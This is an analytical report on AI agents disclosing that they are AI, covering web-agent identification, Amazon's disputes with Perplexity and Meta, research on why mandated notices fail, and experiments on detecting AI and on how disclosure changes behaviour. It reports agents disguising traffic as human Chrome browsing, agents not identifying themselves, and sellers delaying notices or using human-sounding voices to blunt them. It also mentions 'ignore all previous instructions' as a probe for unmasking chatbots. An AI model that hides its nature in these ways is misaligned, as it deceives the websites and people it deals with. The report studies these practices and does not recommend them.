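Few agents had adopted any of this by the end of 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that 21 had no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they are AI. Companies that sell agent-building platforms to businesses generally left disclosure to their customers.

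The finding is weaker evidence that agents don't identify themselves as AI than it may seem. The researchers read public documents and did not test the agents, and an agent may identify itself without its documentation saying so. Developers commented substantively on only four of the 30 entries. The Index also predates August 2026, when Article 50(1) began to apply and gave providers a strong reason to change their products.

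The documents are more informative about web traffic. Seven of the 30 agents had published stable User-Agent names and network addresses that websites could check. Six used Chrome-like names, along with home or local network addresses, so that their traffic looked like a person's. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer said that website operators could no longer tell human visitors, legitimate agents and content-scraping bots apart. These findings don't show how the same agents introduce themselves in phone calls and emails.

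Developers have a practical reason to hide their agents. For *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) requested pages from thousands of the most popular websites in October 2026, changing only the name their software declared. Each percentage below is a share of the sites that served pages to the software when it called itself Chrome.

| Declared name | Sites that refused it |
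|---|---|
| Firefox | 0.5% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% |
| Claude-User (fetches pages for Claude's users) | 17.7% |
| ChatGPT-User (fetches pages for ChatGPT's users) | 21.2% |
| GPTBot (collects training data for OpenAI) | 26.2% |

When the software went back to identifying itself as Chrome, 61% of the refusals on a university network and 69% of those on a home connection disappeared. In those cases, the agent had lost access because it identified itself honestly instead of claiming to be Chrome.

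But the researchers' software was using other companies' names, so the websites had good reason to distrust it. Chen and colleagues therefore used Anthropic's real fetcher, which uses network addresses that Anthropic has published, to request 180 pages that websites had refused to give their imitation. It retrieved 77% of the pages and declined to retrieve another 14%, while the websites blocked only 2%. Most of the websites had evidently refused the imitation because its name was unproven, not because they wanted to block Anthropic's agent.

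Large companies can prove who they are by publishing their IP address ranges, but small developers may not own any. Chen and colleagues favour signed requests because any operator could use them. Their results support using signed requests to read web pages, although they tested only one company's verified fetcher. A signature won't remove a shop's commercial reasons for refusing to let an agent buy something.

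### Amazon, Perplexity and Meta

A business can use a shopping agent's identification to keep it out. In November 2025, Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* reported that Amazon had added a rule against ChatGPT-User. Amazon could single it out because OpenAI's software identifies itself by that name.

Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon objected that the assistant was shopping without identifying itself, while Perplexity argued that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. Perplexity's argument has some force, since a shopper who sends a friend to the supermarket doesn't expect the cashier to ask who the friend is buying for. But the friend is buying for one shopper, and a shop may reasonably want to know when software is operating thousands of its customers' accounts.

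Amazon sued, and in March 2026 it won a preliminary injunction that kept Comet's assistant out of Amazon accounts. The Ninth Circuit federal appeals court overturned the injunction on 4 August. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to succeed under federal or Californian computer crime law.

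The decision did not establish a right to use an agent. The court ruled only on the meaning of "access" on the facts before it, according to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). The court left other claims open, including tort claims over what the assistant does, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

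Amazon then turned to its terms of use. On 20 September it began blocking Meta's Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). It complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' credentials (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent cannot see users' passwords or payment methods. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, relying on contract law and accusing the company of misleading the appeals court.

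Websites usually tell bots to stay away through a public file called robots.txt, which lists them by name. Manic (2026) points out in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* that this didn't work against Muse, which had no name to list. Amazon therefore shut out both Muse and an agent that had given its name, and complained that Muse had not identified itself. A developer watching these events would see little benefit in having an agent identify itself honestly to Amazon.

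Amazon's security concerns may be genuine, and it compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. But Amazon also has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and critics suspect that its rules protect it from competitors. Someone who finds the website difficult to use because of poor sight or a tremor may depend on an agent of their choice, so banning that agent would come close to shutting them out of the shop. A law requiring agents to identify themselves to businesses would also need to limit businesses' grounds for refusing them, because it would give dominant shops a reliable way to detect agents and exclude them.

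### A call to the clinic

Now suppose Tomas's agent phones the clinic to move his blood test from Thursday to the following week and to ask for the result of an earlier test. Each row of the table adds something to the disclosures above it.

| What the agent discloses | What the receptionist can now do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Treat the caller as a person, perhaps a relative | The receptionist trusts a family tie that doesn't exist |
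| It is an AI | Repeat the details back, or ask to speak to a person | The receptionist doesn't know which patient is involved |
| It is calling for Tomas Berg, with his date of birth | Find the appointment | Anyone who knows these details could have sent the agent |
| It may accept any weekday morning but no extra fee | Offer suitable times and finish in one call | The agent may have misunderstood its instructions |
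| Tomas will answer questions on a given number | Ask him about anything unclear | The number may belong to an impostor |
| A credential from Tomas that the clinic can check | Confirm that he authorised these requests | Someone may have stolen the credential |

Identity disclosure alone hardly helps with either request. Once the receptionist has Tomas's name and the limits of the agent's authority, they can easily move the blood test, and at worst a mistake would mean a wasted journey for him. But the clinic can't take back a test result after telling the wrong person, so the receptionist needs proof first. That could be a digital credential, or they can hang up and phone Tomas on the number already in his file. Calling back defeats a forged identifier without new technology, but it takes the clinic's time and removes much of the convenience of having an agent.

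An agent can also name its principal too early. If it phones five psychiatric clinics to ask about waiting times, none of them needs to know who is looking for treatment. The European Commission makes no exception for such enquiries. A more protective rule would let the agent call on behalf of "a private patient" and give the patient's name only when it makes a booking.

The order of the disclosures may matter too. A receptionist who dislikes automated calls may hang up after "I'm an AI assistant", before learning that a patient is waiting. If the patient, Tomas Berg, lost his speech in a stroke, he can't make the call himself. The assistant could say, "I'm an AI assistant calling for your patient Tomas Berg, who can't speak on the phone." That gives the receptionist a reason to stay on the line, but it also reveals something about his health to whoever picks up, so Tomas should decide whether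 the assistant mentions it.

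## Why do mandated notices often fail, and when do they work?

A receptionist who hears that an AI is calling for Tomas Berg can use that information immediately to look up his appointment. Many legally required notices reach people who have no such use for them. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) argue that this is the normal result. They found several hundred disclosure requirements in the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois, including rules for pawnshops, car-towing companies and dog breeders. After reviewing the research on whether such rules help, they concluded that mandated disclosure "chronically fails to accomplish its purpose".

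### Lawmakers, companies and recipients

In their account, the problems begin with lawmakers' reasons for choosing disclosure. A scandal creates pressure to act, and requiring a notice costs the government almost nothing and doesn't restrict prices or products. It appeals both to people who trust markets and to people who value personal autonomy. The Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which requires lenders to state their interest rates and fees, passed the US Senate 92 to 0. When problems persist, lawmakers usually add to a notice and rarely shorten it.

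The 12 state laws on companion chatbots fit the pattern well, although California's AB 410 shows that a disclosure bill can still fail to pass. A politically convenient rule can still be useful, but a large majority for a disclosure law is poor evidence that the law will work.

Companies and professionals who must give a notice often comply only in form. When US health plans had to reveal how they paid their doctors, almost none mentioned that the payments might influence treatment, and more often they described the payments as rewards for better care. One unit of the University of Michigan's hospital used a single consent statement for all its varied procedures and gave it to patients just before the procedure. Even those willing to disclose struggle with complicated rules. A legal scholar quoted by Ben-Shahar and Schneider found that the Federal Reserve's own pamphlets on how to follow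 the Truth in Lending rules violated those rules.

An AI notice is much easier to get right, because the company has to state only one fact, which it already knows. The main way a company could comply without clearly informing people is to use vague wording, such as the "virtual assistant" greeting that the European Commission rejects.

Mandated notices fail mainly because many recipients don't read them, many who read them don't understand them, and many who understand them don't use them. In one study, researchers mailed people an explanation of how their health plan paid doctors, then phoned to quiz them and repeat the main points. Most still couldn't answer more than half of the questions. In another, fewer than half of breast cancer patients understood survival rates, although the patients considered the rates important and had consulted many sources. Ben-Shahar and Schneider add that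 people often don't want to make the decisions that notices are meant to inform, and that the sicker and older patients are, the less they want to.

### Overload and habituation

Disclosure fatigue occurs when a notice loses its effect because people have too much to read (overload) or see the same notice too often (habituation). Overload can come from one long document or from too many documents, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider call the second the accumulation problem. They illustrate it with an imaginary man, Chris, who reads everything the law wants him to read, from the warning on his toaster to his airline's terms, and misses most of a football game.

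Their later essay in The Regulatory Review, *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, describes how the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau designed a clearer mortgage form. The form did well in laboratory tests, but at an actual closing, borrowers receive at least 50 forms, which can easily exceed 100 pages. Each agency can improve its own form, but none has the authority to reduce the total amount of paperwork.

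Few people read long documents. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. A seller has little reason to rewrite its terms for so few customers, which weakens some economists' hope that a few careful readers will keep sellers honest for everyone else.

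Marotta-Wurgler, in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, found that making software licences easier to find had little effect on how many people read them. Those who did read them were just as likely to buy the software when the terms were one-sided.

These results apply less directly to notices that governments require. Eric Orts, a professor of legal studies, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* that companies' lawyers write much online fine print to protect the companies legally, and that critics shouldn't confuse it with information a regulator has chosen for consumers. The results apply even less to an AI notice at the start of a call, because nobody has to open it.

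People stop responding to a signal they have seen many times without consequence. This habituation threatens short notices as well as long ones. Irfan (2026), in *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise*, predicts that it will happen to AI labels and points to cookie banners, the pop-ups that ask permission to track website visitors. He reports that in recent experiments many users got into the habit of accepting everything on every site.

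Irfan's article is an opinion piece and gives no figures, and the habit may have other causes. He says that the design of the banners and the effort of refusing strongly affect what people choose. Someone who presses "accept" because "reject" is two screens away may still have read the banner. Ignoring a familiar notice can also be sensible if the reader already knows what it says. Habituation does harm when the notice is occasionally important, as with a browser's security warning, because after 50 false alarms a person may click past a real one.

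Television has made the warning that US police give suspects about their right to silence and a lawyer one of the most familiar notices in the world. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite estimates that between 78% and 96% of suspects waive these rights. Fear and pressure may explain much of that, but people can also misunderstand a warning they know well. In one group of college students who said they knew their rights, nearly 96% believed they would lose their right to a lawyer if they confessed.

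The people who give a notice can tire of it too. After some US states required that breast cancer patients be told about alternatives to removing the whole breast, the use of breast-conserving surgery rose by 6% to 13%, but the increase lasted only 3 to 12 months. Most patients were presumably hearing the information for the first time, so their doctors had more likely grown used to it. An AI agent should at least be able to repeat a notice many times without becoming less clear.

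Overload and habituation call for different remedies. Shortening a notice reduces overload but does nothing about habituation, while repeating it makes habituation more likely.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

A notice can also change the behaviour of the person who gives it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with advisers who had a conflict of interest because they gained from giving bad advice. The experiment, which Cain's dissertation describes in detail, involved 147 students. Some estimated the value of the coins in six jars, and the others advised them. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30, while estimators saw it for about ten seconds from about three feet away.

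Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one version of the experiment, a note in large bold type below the advice revealed this conflict. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, conflict hidden | Adviser paid for high guesses, conflict disclosed |
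|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosing the conflict led advisers to raise their suggestions by another $4. Estimators seem to have trusted the advice somewhat less, but not enough to make up for the extra exaggeration. Their average guess of $18.14 was almost exactly right only because guesses that were far too high offset guesses that were far too low.

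Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. Advisers may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. Advisers may also inflate their advice because they expect the listener to discount it.

The fall in estimators' earnings in this experiment narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The students also tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes moved their estimates closer to the truth. Cain therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people with better information advised on or estimated the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh. This time estimators did discount conflicted advice significantly, but he reports that disclosure affected payoffs similarly.

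Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias when advisers have a reputation to protect, when clients can punish bad advice, or when professional norms put the client first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that those experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. Their objection is reasonable, although Cain is defending his own earlier result. They also cite evidence that disclosure can pressure people to follow advice, because rejecting it then looks like an accusation. That pressure is weaker when people can decline in private.

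Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed too. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) reviews studies of laws that require drug companies to disclose their payments to doctors. A Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of several types of drug, both branded and generic. A federal law had little effect on average payments but led companies to pay larger sums to fewer doctors.

Saying "I am an AI" doesn't reveal a conflict of interest, so the coin-jar result applies more to disclosures of whom an agent is acting for or what it has been told to achieve. Software presumably doesn't feel guilt that a notice could relieve, but the people who write its sales script do. A company could also find by trial and error that a pushier script wins back the sales it loses because of the notice.

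### The case for simple notices

In *TMI?*, Bubb (2015) reviews a later book by Ben-Shahar and Schneider and accepts much of their criticism of mandated disclosure. He rejects their proposal to presume against it and would have regulators test which notices work. His main objection is that they judge notices by whether people make careful, well-informed decisions, when a notice can also work by drawing attention to something at the right moment.

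When Starbucks cafés had to post calorie counts, average calories per purchase fell by 6%. Customers' knowledge of calorie counts did not measurably improve, but more of them mentioned calories, health or nutrition when explaining their choice. In Canada, one study estimated that graphic warnings on cigarette packets cut the smoking rate by 12% to 20%.

Mandatory labels can also reveal information that producers would rather withhold. Before the United States required nutrition labels, producers typically labelled their low-fat salad dressings and left the fattier ones unlabelled. After labels became mandatory, sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly. Ben-Shahar and Schneider count nutrition labelling among the relative successes, but they note that tastes may already have been changing and that people who cut down on one fatty food tend to eat more of another.

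Bubb also identifies a drawback of notices that push everyone's beliefs in the same direction. In survey data he analysed, 41.5% of smokers underestimated their risk of dying from smoking. A frightening picture would make those smokers' beliefs more accurate and the beliefs of the other 58.5% less accurate. Governments can accept this because they want people to smoke less anyway. They have no such reason to want people to trust every AI agent less, including those that give better answers than human staff.

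Some disclosure works by changing how the disclosing company behaves. Orts mentions energy-efficiency labels and greenhouse gas reporting, which may shame firms into improving even if few consumers study the numbers. His comparison with passports and tax returns is less convincing, because those inform governments, which have staff to read them and the power to act.

### The dispute over restaurant grades

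For years, the best-known success of mandated disclosure was the hygiene grade cards that Los Angeles County introduced in 1998 for restaurants to display in their windows. Diners can understand an A or a C at a glance, and can go elsewhere if they don't like the grade. Jin and Leslie concluded in 2003 that the cards had caused restaurants to improve their hygiene, and that hospitalisations for food poisoning had fallen by 20%. According to Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), even Ben-Shahar and Schneider had treated restaurant grading as an exception to their argument.

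Ho then examined restaurant grading in San Diego and New York. According to Bubb's summary, nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A, and a New York restaurant's score in one year did little to predict its scores at later inspections. Neither city's system produced a health benefit. Even a simple grade gives diners little information if the inspections behind it don't reliably distinguish between restaurants.

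The Los Angeles result was also disputed. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reported that better data and methods did not support the 20% fall. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before grading began, so illness there was likely to fall afterwards even without grading.

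In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their finding of a decline, but acknowledged that it was pronounced only in comparison with central and northern California and statistically insignificant in comparison with the rest of Southern California. If the grades caused the decline, they must have improved health well beyond the county that introduced them. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, question whether they did. The grades may still have made kitchens cleaner, but the 20% figure is no longer reliable evidence that they kept people out of hospital.

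### Fee limits against a notice

None of these studies compares a notice with another kind of protection for the same people. The CARD Act of 2009, a US credit card law, makes that comparison possible because it included both.

The Act barred banks from charging customers for exceeding their credit limit unless the customer had agreed to such fees in advance. It also reduced the typical late fee from about $40 to $25, or $35 for customers who had already paid late recently. Monthly statements had to include a repayment notice showing how long the debt would last, and what it would cost, if the customer made only minimum payments. The notice also had to show the monthly payment that would clear the debt in 36 months.

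*Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, by Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, measured the effects using data on 160 million accounts at the eight largest US banks. It compared consumer cards with small business cards, which the Act did not cover and which had followed similar trends before it.

| Part of the Act | Measured effect | Estimated saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on fees | Borrowing costs fell by 1.6% of balances | $11.9 billion |
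| Repayment notice | Share of accounts paying at about the 36-month rate rose by 0.4 percentage points, from a base of 5.3% | At most $57 million |

The fee limits thus saved customers more than 200 times as much as the notice. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that banks recovered the lost fees by charging more interest, and could rule out with 95% confidence that higher interest had cancelled more than 61% of the saving. Even a 61% loss would leave about $4.6 billion, some 80 times the most that the notice could have saved. The limits helped people with poor credit scores most, saving them about $58 per account per year, compared with about $8 for other customers.

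The notice failed even though its content was useful. Suppose someone owes $3,000 at 16.5% interest, the average rate before the Act, and buys nothing more with the card. By the researchers' formula, paying $105 a month would clear the debt in 36 months and cost about $770 in interest. Paying $60 a month would take 83 months and cost nearly $2,000. The notice gave customers similar figures for their own debt and a specific amount to pay, yet only about 4 more accounts in every 1,000 moved to that rate of repayment.

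Many customers probably never saw the notice. Banks only had to print it on monthly statements, which people who bank online rarely open, so a more visible version might have done better. The comparison also favours fee limits because lawmakers can identify and cap a fee, whereas the right speed for repaying a debt depends on the borrower's circumstances. A notice may be the best tool where people's interests differ that much. But where lawmakers can identify the harmful practice, the CARD Act's results suggest that restricting it protects far more people, including those who never open their statements.

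### Would a one-line AI notice work?

Bubb quotes Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, who studied 18 disclosure policies and concluded that people tend to act on new information only if it is valuable to them, fits the way they already make choices, and is easy to understand. The evidence above suggests further conditions. The table applies them to the sales call in which an AI agent offers Ana a repair plan for 1,200 euros.

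| Condition | "This is an AI assistant" |
|---|---|
| The notice is easy to understand | Yes: it requires no arithmetic or legal knowledge |
| It reaches people without any effort on their part | Yes, if the agent says it aloud |
| It tells them something new | Often on an unexpected call, but rarely in a chatbot they have opened themselves |
| It is rare enough to stand out | For now, but less so as AI calls become common |
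| It bears on the decision | Only weakly, because it doesn't mention the price or the cover |
| It suggests an obvious next step | No |
| It pushes the company to improve | A little: the seller might use human staff, but has no grade to raise |

The usual complaint about fine print doesn't apply here, because Ana doesn't have to open anything and will probably understand the sentence. In this respect, the AI notice is more like a restaurant grade than a software licence.

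The comparison with restaurant grades fails when Ana has to decide what to do. A diner who sees a C knows that it is worse than an A and can eat elsewhere. "AI" is not a low grade, and Ana has no other caller to choose. The notice gives her a reason to be careful but doesn't specify what to be careful about. Very few people changed what they did even when the repayment notice gave them an exact sum to pay.

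A seller could add a next step to the notice: "Before you agree, check whether your home insurance already covers these repairs." That would help Ana more than knowing that the caller is an AI, and it would help just as much if the caller were human. But regulators would need different wording for repair plans, loans and medical advice, and each addition would lengthen the notice until it again gave people more than they could take in.

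Habituation is harder to avoid, because the rules require the repetition. *The No Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* proposes reserving a standard warning box for contract terms that are both unexpected and unfavourable, so that people have a reason to pay attention to it. The EU's rule on AI notices, by contrast, requires the same message from a harmless booking agent and a high-pressure seller. If Ana hears it from her pharmacy, her bank and her electricity company every week, it will not make her wary when the repair seller calls.

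The notice might even hurt her later. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019), in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, found that after people discovered a seller had deceived them, contract clauses they hadn't read when they signed still harmed them. If Ana learns that the agent lied about the plan, she may remember that it told her it was an AI, blame herself for continuing the call, and never complain.

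## What changes when people learn that a seeming human is an AI?

Ana learns something from the words "This is an AI assistant" only if she had taken the caller for a human or wasn't sure. Researchers have used versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as a person, to measure how often people mistake an AI for a human. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had people exchange text messages with a human and an AI system at the same time and then decide which was the human.

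If people had only been guessing, the AI would have won half of these five-minute games. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 won 73% when the researchers told it to act like an introverted young person who used internet slang, so people found it more convincing than the real humans. When told only to seem human, it won 36%. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, won 23%. In a later experiment with 15-minute games, GPT-5 won 59% using the same persona. People who often used chatbots were not consistently better at spotting the AI.

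A chatbot is therefore much less likely to pass as human by accident than when someone has written a persona for it. But unlike Ana, the players had the advantage of knowing that one of their two partners was a machine. They did best when they typed nonsense or commands such as "ignore all previous instructions", which few people would type when talking to a saleswoman.

People also notice fewer clues in newer models' writing. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, gave more than 3,800 people pairs of short written answers, one by a human and one by an AI. On a scale where 0 means guessing, people scored 1.1 to 1.4 against GPT-4 but only 0.3 to 0.8 against GPT-5. A simple statistical model could still identify GPT-5's answers with 92.5% accuracy from features such as punctuation and typing errors.

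People are better at recognising AI agents in some settings than in others. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), participants in live group chats generally recognised the AI agents, although some agents passed as human. The agents included fairly small models, which may have made them easier to recognise.

### Voices on the telephone

Studies conflict on how well people recognize AI voices. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners correctly identified recordings of AI voices about 60% of the time. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people heard the opening seconds of scam calls and were right 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Most of them mistook six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. With so few listeners and only two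 human speakers, the exact figure means little, but these people couldn't reliably tell AI and human voices apart. Many treated pauses and filler words as signs of a human, but the researchers had written the same "uh" and "um" into both versions of the script.

People recognized AI voices more often in longer exchanges. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded volunteers talking with nine voice systems and asked 397 people to judge the recordings. The judges took the systems for human 7% to 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real people speaking English. The systems' sentences made sense, but their rhythm and emotion sounded wrong. A clip of a few seconds doesn't show how a voice reacts to what someone has just said, which may explain much of the difference from Bhatti's result. The systems also date from 2025 or earlier, and AI voices have been improving quickly.

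All these listeners knew they might be hearing an AI, but people who answer an ordinary phone call have no such warning. The ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling "real estate assistant" raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026) describes a Brisbane radio host who talked for several minutes with "Daniel", a property sales caller, before she realised he was an AI. In the invented example of 1,000 sales calls, 40% of the people who noticed the disclosure had thought the caller was human. That assumption seems reasonable for a good voice and an unsuspecting listener, although the true share will vary widely between systems.

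### Fewer sales and shorter calls

The largest known effect of disclosure comes from a field experiment on sales calls. Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*, analysed calls to more than 6,200 customers, whom a company had randomly assigned to chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that didn't disclose that they were machines sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When chatbots disclosed this before the conversation began, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

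Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and ended the calls sooner. They considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although disclosure did not change its competence. The effect was weaker when the disclosure came later in the call or the customer had previous experience with AI. Where the law sets no time for the notice, as in Maine, sellers therefore have a commercial reason to delay it.

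The experiment is now seven years old, and its chatbots followed a tightly structured script. A later telephone experiment found a much smaller effect. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) randomly varied how an automated dispatcher spoke to 11,000 drivers on the Chinese freight platform YunYou. When the dispatcher disclosed at the start that it was an AI, drivers were about 11% less likely to respond.

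The two figures measure different things, since responding to a call commits a person to much less than buying something. The drivers also had a better reason to stay on the line, because the dispatcher was offering them paid work. In the invented example, 25% of the people who learned something new acted differently. These experiments suggest that the real share could be far higher on a sales call and lower when people want what the caller offers.

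Xu and colleagues also gave the dispatcher interjections and filler words. Drivers then responded more often, talked for about 25% longer and were about 10% more likely to say they would accept an order. According to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Making voice chatbots more effective by design* (2023), the benefit was similar whether or not the dispatcher disclosed that it was a machine, and YunYou has since adopted the more human-sounding style.

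A company can therefore comply with a disclosure rule and still use a more human voice to win back people the notice would have put off. That is probably harmless for a driver who needs a load, but on the call to Ana, a warm, slightly hesitant voice could undo the caution the notice created. The drivers also revealed more to the dispatcher that sounded more human, so a notice may not stop people from sharing what they would normally keep private.

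The UNC article dates from 2023, so the dispatcher also predates current voice agents. Grabe and Lübke (2025), in *Justification for AI Use*, registered a field experiment in which an agent that runs on a large language model will phone people to arrange appointments for a large technology company. Some people will hear an extra sentence explaining why the company is using AI. If the explanation keeps them from hanging up, companies will have another way to reduce the effect of a notice. But the trial tests whether people accept the agent, and the size of the drop in sales with a current agent remains uncertain.

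### A loss of cooperation

People also cooperate less with a partner they believe to be a machine, even when its behaviour gives them no reason to. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) tested this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players earn more if both cooperate than if neither does, but each is tempted to take advantage of the other. The 698 participants played at least 50 rounds with either a human or a bot. The researchers told about half of them the truth about their partner and misled the rest.

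Bots that passed as human got more cooperation than real humans did, mainly because they sustained cooperation, while it declined between humans. When people knew their partner was a bot, cooperation dropped by about ten percentage points, which erased this advantage. People also cooperated less with humans they believed to be bots, so the drop depended on the label.

Playing more rounds didn't remove the prejudice. The researchers also told 190 other participants that people do better if they treat the bot as a human, but this made almost no difference. The bots couldn't talk, so the result may not apply directly to an agent that can explain itself or make promises. Still, the result suggests that a company can't easily restore trust by telling people that its AI is cooperative.

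### Feeling heard and trusting advice

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* recounts a study by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) of replies to people who wanted to feel heard. AI-generated replies generally seemed more supportive than human ones, but people felt less heard when they believed that a reply came from an AI. When the researchers labelled all the replies accurately, the AI replies lost their advantage and did only as well as the human ones.

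*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports that another research team has since replicated the effect. In that experiment, an AI wrote every reply, and the researchers randomly labelled some as human. People found the "human" replies more empathetic, but less so if they suspected that an AI had edited them. Suspicion had some of the same effect as a label, which hurts people who write their own messages and get no credit for it.

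Labels also affect trust in practical advice. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, researchers attributed the same medical advice to a human, an AI, or a human helped by an AI. People rated the AI version as less reliable and less empathetic, each by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, which is a small effect. They found it just as easy to understand. Saying that a human had also been involved did not improve the ratings.

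The ratings alone don't show how much trust the advice deserved, so they can't establish whether the AI label left people better calibrated.

### The force of an argument

A label has less effect on whether an argument changes someone's mind. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave people AI-generated messages about public policies, which moved their views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Some participants were told that an AI had written the message, some were told that a human had, and some saw no label. Almost 95% of those who saw a label believed it, yet the labels did not significantly affect how far people changed their views, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

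Earlier results look less consistent. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments to be significantly less persuasive when the researchers attributed them to an AI. But people can rate an argument as unpersuasive and still be influenced by it. In another experiment in the survey, people who learned that advice came from an AI considered its source less competent, but they rated the advice just as highly and were just as willing to use it.

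A speaker's identity might matter more in conversation than in a written message. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, with 955 people who held a conspiracy belief or another belief that experts reject. Each chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which argued against the belief. Some knew they were talking to an AI, while others were told it was an "expert". Confidence in conspiracy beliefs fell by about 10 points out of 100, and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5. How the speaker was described made no significant difference.

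The deception only partly worked. In the "expert" group, 45% of people clearly described their partner as human afterwards, and 21% suspected an AI. Excluding the people who suspected an AI didn't change the result, but that comparison is weaker evidence than the original randomized comparison.

A newer experiment did find that people were less persuaded when they knew they were talking to an AI. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 debate COVID-19 conspiracy theories with people who had negative attitudes towards the vaccine. Confidence in the theory fell by about 13 points among people who thought they were talking to a human and by about 7 among those who knew it was an AI. Ballot and colleagues had expected the opposite because they thought people would be less defensive with a machine. But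 people saw the AI as less neutral, which seemed to account for much of the gap.

The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which left about 180 in that group. If those 87 had responded like the people who knew they were talking to an AI, the gap would have been about 4 points rather than 6. The subject may also explain some of the difference, since people may care more about who is speaking when their own health is at stake. Ballot and colleagues suspect that people have become warier of AI since the earlier experiment.

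The experiments show that knowing a speaker is an AI affects whether people engage with it, how much they trust it and how its words make them feel. It has less effect on how persuasive they find its arguments, probably because a good reason to doubt a conspiracy theory is still a good reason when it comes from a machine. Even in Ballot's experiment, the speaker identified as an AI kept more than half of its influence. If Ana hangs up when she hears the notice, she won't hear the seller's arguments, but if she stays on the line, the notice may do little to make her doubt a false but plausible claim about her pipes.

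Learning about a speaker's motives may affect people more than learning that the speaker is an AI. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people found a language model less persuasive after a warning that it was politically biased. That result favours disclosing intent over disclosing identity, since knowing the intent gives people a reason to discount what they hear.

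### When does a changed decision protect someone?

Ballot's experiment shows that a change in behaviour isn't always protection. The AI was arguing against conspiracy theories, so people who resisted it because of the label kept more confidence in a false belief. The same resistance would have protected them if the AI had been spreading those theories, but they couldn't tell from the label which it was doing.

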